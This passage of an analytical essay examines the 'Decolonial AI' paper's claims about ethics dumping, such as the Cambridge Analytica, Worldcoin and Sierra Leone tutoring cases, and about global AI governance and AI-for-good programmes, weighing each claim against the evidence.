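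Malagasy workers could lack protection for a different reason. The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a platform as an organisation that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work. It also covers intermediaries in a platform's subcontracting chain. A small company in Antananarivo whose human managers deal directly with a French start-up might be neither a platform nor such an intermediary. States may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions.

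The convention binds only the states that ratify it. No ratification had been reported by early December 2026, though BWI's *Mauritius*, a notice from an international builders' union, says that the Mauritian labour minister promised in September to ratify soon. Governments did not divide along colonial lines in the vote. Indonesia, Namibia, Spain and Australia voted for the convention, the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain, Bangladesh and India abstained. Jaiman and Garg (2026) discuss India's abstention in *ILO'S Convention For Platform Workers*.

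### Testing abroad and the charge of ethics dumping

In 2020 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, began offering Venezuelans training and a minimum hourly wage. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro report in *How do platforms pay data workers?* that the scheme was called an "experiment", targeted a country in deep crisis, and lasted about a year. The terms were better than usual, but the company could withdraw them whenever it had learned enough.

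The third site, beta-testing, concerns experiments more dangerous than routine trials of early software, which are mostly harmless when users are willing and can leave. "Decolonial AI" places these experiments in a much older history of testing on people who could neither consent nor leave. Britain used its colonies to test new medical and scientific practices. In the United States, nineteenth-century doctors developed gynaecology partly by experimenting on enslaved Black women. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee syphilis study left their subjects untreated for forty years, long after penicillin had become the standard cure.

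After this history, "Decolonial AI" turns to "ethics dumping", the practice of taking harmful or unethical research to places where people have less protection. Mohamed, Png and Isaac regard testing as clearly exploitative when an organisation uses another country specifically because it lacks safeguards, or because the test would be illegal at home. This criterion is useful because it doesn't condemn every trial in a poor country. But it is hard to apply, because it depends on why the organisation chose the place, and companies rarely put such reasons in writing.

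Only one of the paper's three cases involves testing in another country. New Zealand's own government planned the child-welfare trial, and the third case took place in an American city.

### Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that grew out of SCL, a British company. It became notorious in March 2018, when newspapers reported that it had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people without their permission. "Decolonial AI" says that the firm tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. According to the paper, the firm chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weak.

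The 2017 Kenyan campaign cannot have been a rehearsal for the Brexit referendum or Donald Trump's election. Those votes took place in June and November 2016, and Kenyans voted in August 2017. However, the firm had also worked in Kenya's 2013 election, and that campaign and the Nigerian one came before both votes.

It is reasonable to call these countries testing grounds. Kenya had no general data protection law until 2019, while Britain passed its first in 1984. In Nigeria the firm worked for supporters of President Goodluck Jonathan. Former employees told *The Guardian* about hacked material on his opponent, Muhammadu Buhari, and a violent video meant to frighten voters away from Buhari. A British campaign that used such methods would have risked prosecution. Christopher Wylie, the former employee who exposed the firm, told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that its work in poorer countries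 was modern-day colonialism.

But weak laws may have made the work easier without being the reason for it. Clients paid the firm to work in both countries, which is enough to explain why it was there. Its best-known technique, predicting personality from Facebook profiles, relied mainly on data it had gathered about Americans in 2014, so the United States was the testing ground for that tool.

The firm's influence is also doubtful. An executive, secretly filmed by Channel 4 News, boasted of having twice rebranded the Kenyan president's party and written its manifesto. In a March 2018 article, Gabrielle Lynch, Justin Willis and Nic Cheeseman, who study African elections, advised readers to be sceptical of such claims. Kenyan politicians had been mobilising voters through ethnic loyalties and local networks long before consultants arrived, and in Nigeria the firm's candidate lost. Joshua Kalla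 and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact from campaigns has, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, finished investigating Cambridge Analytica in October 2020. She found that it had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that some of its staff thought its public claims were exaggerated. She also found that, apart from some early enquiries, it had taken no part in the referendum on leaving the European Union. When Mohamed and colleagues wrote, many people still believed that the firm had tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in the United States and Britain. Denham's findings undermine most of the British part of that claim.

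None of this excuses the firm. Spreading a frightening video in a country with a history of election violence is wrong even if nobody changes their vote, because it risks violence as well as a false result. British officials governed Kenya through ethnic districts and helped to make ethnicity a basis for politics. That history explains why divisive campaigning is so risky there better than it explains why the firm came. Mohamed and colleagues also ask why the firm's conduct became an international scandal only once it seemed to have affected Western democracies, and that criticism holds despite all the corrections.

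### New Orleans, Worldcoin and a tutoring trial

Palantir, an American data company, began giving New Orleans police free software in 2012 to identify people likely to commit or suffer violence. Because the software was a gift, it did not receive the public scrutiny that a purchase would have, and members of the city council said they had not known about it. The city ended the arrangement in 2018, soon after the press revealed it. The lack of safeguards clearly mattered, and most of the city's residents are Black. But the test was not exported to another country, and the history of slavery and segregation explains the case better than the idea of ethics dumping does.

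Worldcoin, now called World, is closer to the kind of testing "Decolonial AI" describes. The project, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises to give them a digital proof that they are human. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi (2022) investigated its early tests for *MIT Technology Review* and found recruiters in several poorer countries offering cash or gifts to people who didn't understand what they were giving up. After the public launch in July 2023, Kenyans queued for tokens worth roughly $50, and about 350,000 had signed up before the government suspended the project in early August.

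Kenya already had a data protection law, so it was not without safeguards. The project also scanned people in Germany and Spain, where regulators later acted against it. The second half of the criterion fits better. In the United States, where the company behind Worldcoin has its headquarters, people could have their eyes scanned but could not receive the tokens that drew crowds in Kenya until 2025, because of uncertainty about American financial rules.

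In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the data. The court ruled that the company had not properly assessed the risks beforehand and that consent obtained by promising cryptocurrency was not valid. The benefit to Kenyans was a small payment of uncertain value. Poverty explains why $50 was so persuasive, and a colonial account adds little to that explanation, although the British once made African men in Kenya carry registration papers with their fingerprints.

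A trial in Sierra Leone, another former British colony, looks very different. In June 2026 Google DeepMind reported, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor had raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger pupils gained most. The company had already tested an AI tutor in five British secondary schools in 2025, with human tutors approving its messages, so it evidently did not go to Sierra Leone to do something it could not do at home.

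The benefit to pupils was also large and direct, unlike in Worldcoin or Tuskegee. A trial without parents' consent or independent ethical approval would still be wrong, however much the pupils learned on average. But a test is not exploitative just because a foreign company runs it in a poor former colony, and this trial's place and purpose do not meet Mohamed and colleagues' criterion.

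## International AI rules and AI for development

The fourth site in "Decolonial AI" is AI governance. It is connected to the third, beta-testing, because weak safeguards made several of those tests easier. Mohamed and colleagues argue that a few rich states and large companies write the norms for AI, and that poorer countries then inherit rules that may not suit their needs or budgets. They class this as dispossession through regulatory policy.

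"Decolonial AI" mentions first-mover advantages and path dependence without explaining how they apply to AI rules. Presumably the idea is that early rules shape the rules that follow, because companies design products around them and later lawmakers find it easier to copy them than to start again.

### Ethics guidelines and the OECD principles

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. American organisations had issued 20 of them, and British organisations had issued 14. No African or South American country had issued one, except through an international body. The reviewers concluded that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others, and worried that the debate would neglect local knowledge and global fairness.

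Jobin and colleagues searched Google with English keywords and accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, a limitation they partly acknowledge. Their count would therefore have missed a Brazilian guideline in Portuguese. These language limits are a weaker explanation for the lack of African documents, since English or French is an official language in much of the continent. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, also cites a later inventory in which Europe and North America accounted for 58% of AI policy frameworks and Africa for 1.4%. But China, which has considerable power over AI, is also missing from the 2019 list.

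More authors from poorer countries might have changed what the guidelines covered. Of the 84 documents, 73 mentioned transparency and only six mentioned solidarity, which includes sharing the benefits of AI. But the guidelines were mostly voluntary, and a Nigerian company loses nothing when Google publishes its principles. Dispossession requires a loss of power or assets, and a lack of authors from poorer countries does not by itself show one.

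The paper's concern about the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the same problem. According to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019), the 36 members adopted them in May 2019 together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. None of the 42 countries was African. Mohamed and colleagues write that partner countries are adopting and enforcing the principles, but the principles are not binding. The paper also does not identify any principle that would harm a poorer country. The principles begin with inclusive growth and sustainable development, then cover human rights, transparency, safety and accountability.

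The principles have had wide influence, though. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* counts more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions that followed the principles by May 2023.

Detailed laws are more likely to impose burdens. Sequera Buzarquis wrote *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* for TEDIC, a digital rights group in Paraguay. She points out that regulation often assumes mature institutions and stable administration, which Paraguay and many other countries lack. She warns against importing the European Union's AI Act unchanged.

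The Act also supports Mohamed and colleagues' answer to the objection about authorship: countries outside a process still face the standards it produces. A Paraguayan developer who sells an AI system in Europe must obey a law on which Paraguay had no vote. But a Swiss developer must do the same, so the problem doesn't closely follow colonial lines, even if the Swiss firm can more easily afford legal advice.

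### The Osaka Track

In June 2019 Japan hosted a summit of the G20, a group of large economies, and asked its guests to sign a declaration launching the "Osaka Track". Mohamed and colleagues describe it as a declaration on data flows and say that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign because it did not represent their interests.

The text, published by Brazil's foreign ministry (Ministério das Relações Exteriores), commits the signatories to negotiate rules on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but contains no rules on data flows itself. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject "Osaka Track" legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, reports that in those talks Japan, the United States and the European Union wanted sweeping rules on data flows and a ban on laws that make companies store data inside a country.

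In the newspaper report that "Decolonial AI" cites, the journalist Kanth also explains the refusal. Japan had circulated a "take-it-or-leave-it" text. The three governments objected to talks among only some WTO members, because the organisation normally decides by consensus. Many developing countries also feared losing the freedom to build up their own digital industries.

The three governments' refusal to sign is good evidence that they thought the process was bad for them, but weaker evidence of dispossession, because refusing is also a use of power and may have gained them something. A participant told Kanth that the summit's main declaration included their core concerns. In it, the G20 (2019) agreed that countries should respect both domestic and international law on data, and reaffirmed an older WTO programme on electronic commerce that India and South Africa preferred. The G20 also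 welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The three countries accepted these principles at the same summit where they rejected the trade talks, though "Decolonial AI" treats both as cases of the same problem.

Former colonies were among both the countries that signed the 2019 Osaka declaration on the digital economy and those that refused. Brazil, Mexico, Senegal and Viet Nam signed it, while India, Indonesia and South Africa were the only G20 members that didn't. China also signed, although Palit (2019) notes that it shared the three countries' reservations about data flows.

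Mohamed and colleagues could reply that refusing does not stop others from writing the rules. If most large economies had agreed on free data flows, Indian companies would still have faced those rules in their export markets. Later events partly support this reply. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for WTO rules on free data flows, and the text that negotiators settled in July 2024 did not include them. India and South Africa avoided the rules they had feared largely because the United States changed its position.

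### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

"Decolonial AI" also quotes a forecast by Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher who became an investor in Beijing. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Lee expected AI to destroy a great many jobs, and he thought governments would have to tax AI companies to support people without work. Most of the profits would go to the United States and China, because companies with more data make better products, which attract more users and bring in more data. Other countries, unable to tax those profits, would have to accept welfare subsidies from one of the two powers and, in exchange, let its companies keep profiting from their citizens.

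Mohamed and colleagues quote only Lee's conclusion and insert "[developing countries]" where he was writing about most countries other than the United States and China. Lee thought growing populations would make things harder in the developing world. But his argument also applies to Germany and Japan, and a division between two AI powers and everyone else is not a colonial one.

Lee was right that American and Chinese companies would lead. So far, neither the bargain he described nor the mass unemployment that was supposed to force countries into it has appeared. He also did not foresee that Chinese companies would give away many of their best models. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it. A year later Microsoft, a competitor, estimated that DeepSeek's use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other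 regions.

People who download a model depend less on the company that made it. They can run it on their own computers without paying the company or sending it any data, and the company can't take it back. They can also adapt it. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages that it had built on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such models matter more if the leading countries limit access to their technology, which they have security reasons to do, according to *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

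Users of free Chinese models still depend on Alibaba or DeepSeek to release the next version, and they need chips, electricity and engineers to run the current one. Png reports that foreign telecoms companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres, and that many African countries have no national data centre. Someone in such a country who uses a free Chinese model may well be renting an American company's computers to run it. The forecast therefore looks more accurate about who would control the industry than about how other countries would have to live.

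### Png's critique of inclusion

By 2022 the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and other bodies were promising "inclusive" AI governance. Writing alone, Png, a co-author of "Decolonial AI", argued that inclusion was only a first step. A body can invite people from poorer countries while the same governments and companies still set the agenda, make the decisions and control the money. Png calls this the "paradox of participation", a term from development studies. For example, international AI initiatives often ask civil society groups to contribute unpaid, which is hardest for the groups with the least money.

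Png adds harms that "Decolonial AI" left out or barely mentioned. Internet providers in many poorer countries pay more to reach the large platforms because the connection points are mostly in rich countries. Patents and licence fees make it expensive to adapt technology to local conditions. Mining, water use and electronic waste do damage near the start and end of the supply chain. Imported systems can fail because their training data came from elsewhere, for example when a program trained on North American traffic is used in Central America.

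These harms are better evidence of dispossession than a count of guidelines, because they fall on identifiable people who pay more or lose control of something. But most of them come from market power, patent law and the location of infrastructure, so reforming AI ethics bodies would do little about them. That may be why Png also wants people in AI governance to deal with trade and intellectual property.

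Png proposes three roles for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups from the Global South:

- They would challenge arrangements that exclude them, as Kenyan groups did when they took the Huduma Namba identity scheme to court.
- They would act as experts on harm. Some South Africans, for instance, associate a new identity card with the population register that the apartheid state used to segregate them.
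- They would offer other forms of governance, including alliances between poorer states such as the Group of 77, and shared decision-making with the communities that a system affects.

Png also corrects the 2020 paper's picture of metropole and periphery. She objects to the idea that poorer countries have been passive in world politics, and points to their influence on international norms after independence. She recognises that a state and its citizens may want different things. In the Kenyan case, the government was the defendant, so giving it more power in an international body would not necessarily have helped the Nubians who feared exclusion from its register.

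### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. They make it possible to compare 2019 with 2026.

| Process | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | 42 governments, with advice from more than 50 experts | Set non-binding principles |
| Osaka Track, 2019 | 24 signatories, including the European Union | Promote trade talks that could lead to binding rules |
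| UN Global Dialogue, from 2026 | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discuss, without binding anyone |
| UN scientific panel, from 2026 | 40 experts who serve as individuals | Report on the evidence, without prescribing policy |

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027. Sidgel (2026), in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, describes the Geneva meeting from the point of view of a Nepali digital rights group. Sidgel found it useful and saw many participants from poorer countries, but thought it paid too little attention to those countries' circumstances. Indigenous communities, disabled people and the environmental effects of AI also received little discussion.

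Money affects who can attend. An outside project supported Sidgel's participation, and the UN's terms rely on voluntary contributions to help people from developing countries take part. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* reports that the Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation, asked in March 2026 for adequate funding and a say in the agenda before others set it.

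Sequera Buzarquis calls civil society's part in AI governance "largely symbolic". She wrote this before the Geneva meeting, drawing partly on experience of the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026, where governments kept civil society groups out of the negotiations. Her criticism is a reason to watch the Dialogue closely, but it isn't evidence of how it went. She also complains that no binding multilateral treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe opened one for signature in 2024, but that hardly answers her objection to rules from Europe.

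The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion article by a former employee of the UN's nuclear agency, claims that more than two thirds of them come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. This method would count a Kenyan with a British passport as a Northerner, so the figure probably exaggerates the imbalance. The writer argues more convincingly that appointing a scientist from a poor country who trained and works in California adds a nationality to the list but leaves the country without a laboratory that could check what the panel says.

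Many more countries can take part in international AI governance than in 2019, but the bodies they have joined cannot make binding rules. The European Union, by contrast, can fine AI companies under its own law. It is therefore fair to call the inclusion limited, although the bodies' lack of power probably has as much to do with powerful states' dislike of UN control as with colonial history. A worldwide forum can do more when governments allow it, as the International Labour Organization's convention on platform work shows.

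### AI for good

The Geneva meeting took place alongside AI for Good, a yearly UN summit that promotes AI as a way to solve social problems. Such programmes are the fifth site. Mohamed and colleagues argue that they can repeat the faults of earlier development aid when experts decide what is good for people without asking them, treat political problems as technical ones, or bring people into a system on terms that harm them.

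British aid is linked to colonial rule partly through its institutions. The government founded the Colonial Development Corporation in 1948 to invest in its colonies, and the same body, now called British International Investment, still invests in Africa and Asia. But many AI projects come from UN agencies and American technology companies, which did not grow out of colonial institutions. The argument that these projects are colonial depends on a similarity of attitude, which is harder to prove.

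Ben Green's *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019), which "Decolonial AI" cites, is about computer science more than colonialism. Green argues that researchers call projects "social good" without saying what they mean by it or how the technology would bring it about. Someone who wants less crime may see a tool that makes police patrols more efficient as good, while someone who thinks the police already have too much power may see it as harmful. A small technical improvement can also strengthen an institution that needs deeper reform.

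Mark Latonero (2019) described a dispute in Yemen in *Stop Surveillance Humanitarianism* (*The New York Times*). The World Food Programme wanted to register people by their fingerprints and irises because it had found that people were stealing food meant for the hungry. The Houthi authorities refused, and in June 2019 the agency suspended part of its aid. Latonero warned that collecting so much data could put vulnerable people in more danger. However, the theft was a real problem, and registration was a reasonable way to reduce it. Colonial history explains little here, since no European empire ruled the northern highlands where the dispute took place.

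A later case fits the paper's argument better. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh for the identity cards they needed to get aid. Bangladesh then gave the details of at least 830,000 people to Myanmar, the country they had fled, so that it could assess whom to take back. Many refugees said nobody had asked their permission to share their details, though the agency maintained that it had sought consent. Colonial history helps explain why the Rohingya were vulnerable. Myanmar's citizenship law favours groups that settled there before 1823, shortly before the first British invasion, and officials treat the Rohingya as later migrants from British India. Like Aadhaar, though, the system was more a register than an AI system.

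Mohamed and colleagues want to reform projects of this kind rather than end them. One work they cite, *AI for social good* (2020) by Nenad Tomašev, Mohamed and others, offers guidelines for partnerships between AI researchers and charities. "Decolonial AI" also describes clear benefits from UN support for AI policy in Uganda and Ghana, but warns that the organisations behind such work still belong to the centres of power.

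"Decolonial AI" suggests a remedy called co-development, in which the people a system will affect help to design it. Its example is a project by Michael Katell and colleagues (2020), who worked with community groups in Seattle on a toolkit that helps residents recognise and question the surveillance and decision systems their city uses. The project is sensible, but it took place in a rich American city and produced a way to challenge AI, so it provides little evidence that co-development would improve an AI project in a refugee camp or a poor farming district.

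Research on development aid gives some reason to doubt that co-development helps the most vulnerable people. Png quotes a 1999 article by Frances Cleaver, which found "little evidence" that participation improves their lives in the long run. In *Localizing Development* (2013), Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed about 500 studies for the World Bank and found that the people who take part in local projects tend to be richer, better educated and male. Co-development could therefore let a community's most powerful members control a project in everyone's name. Letting the others refuse to take part and still receive help would protect them better. The Rohingya did not have that choice when they needed a card to get aid.
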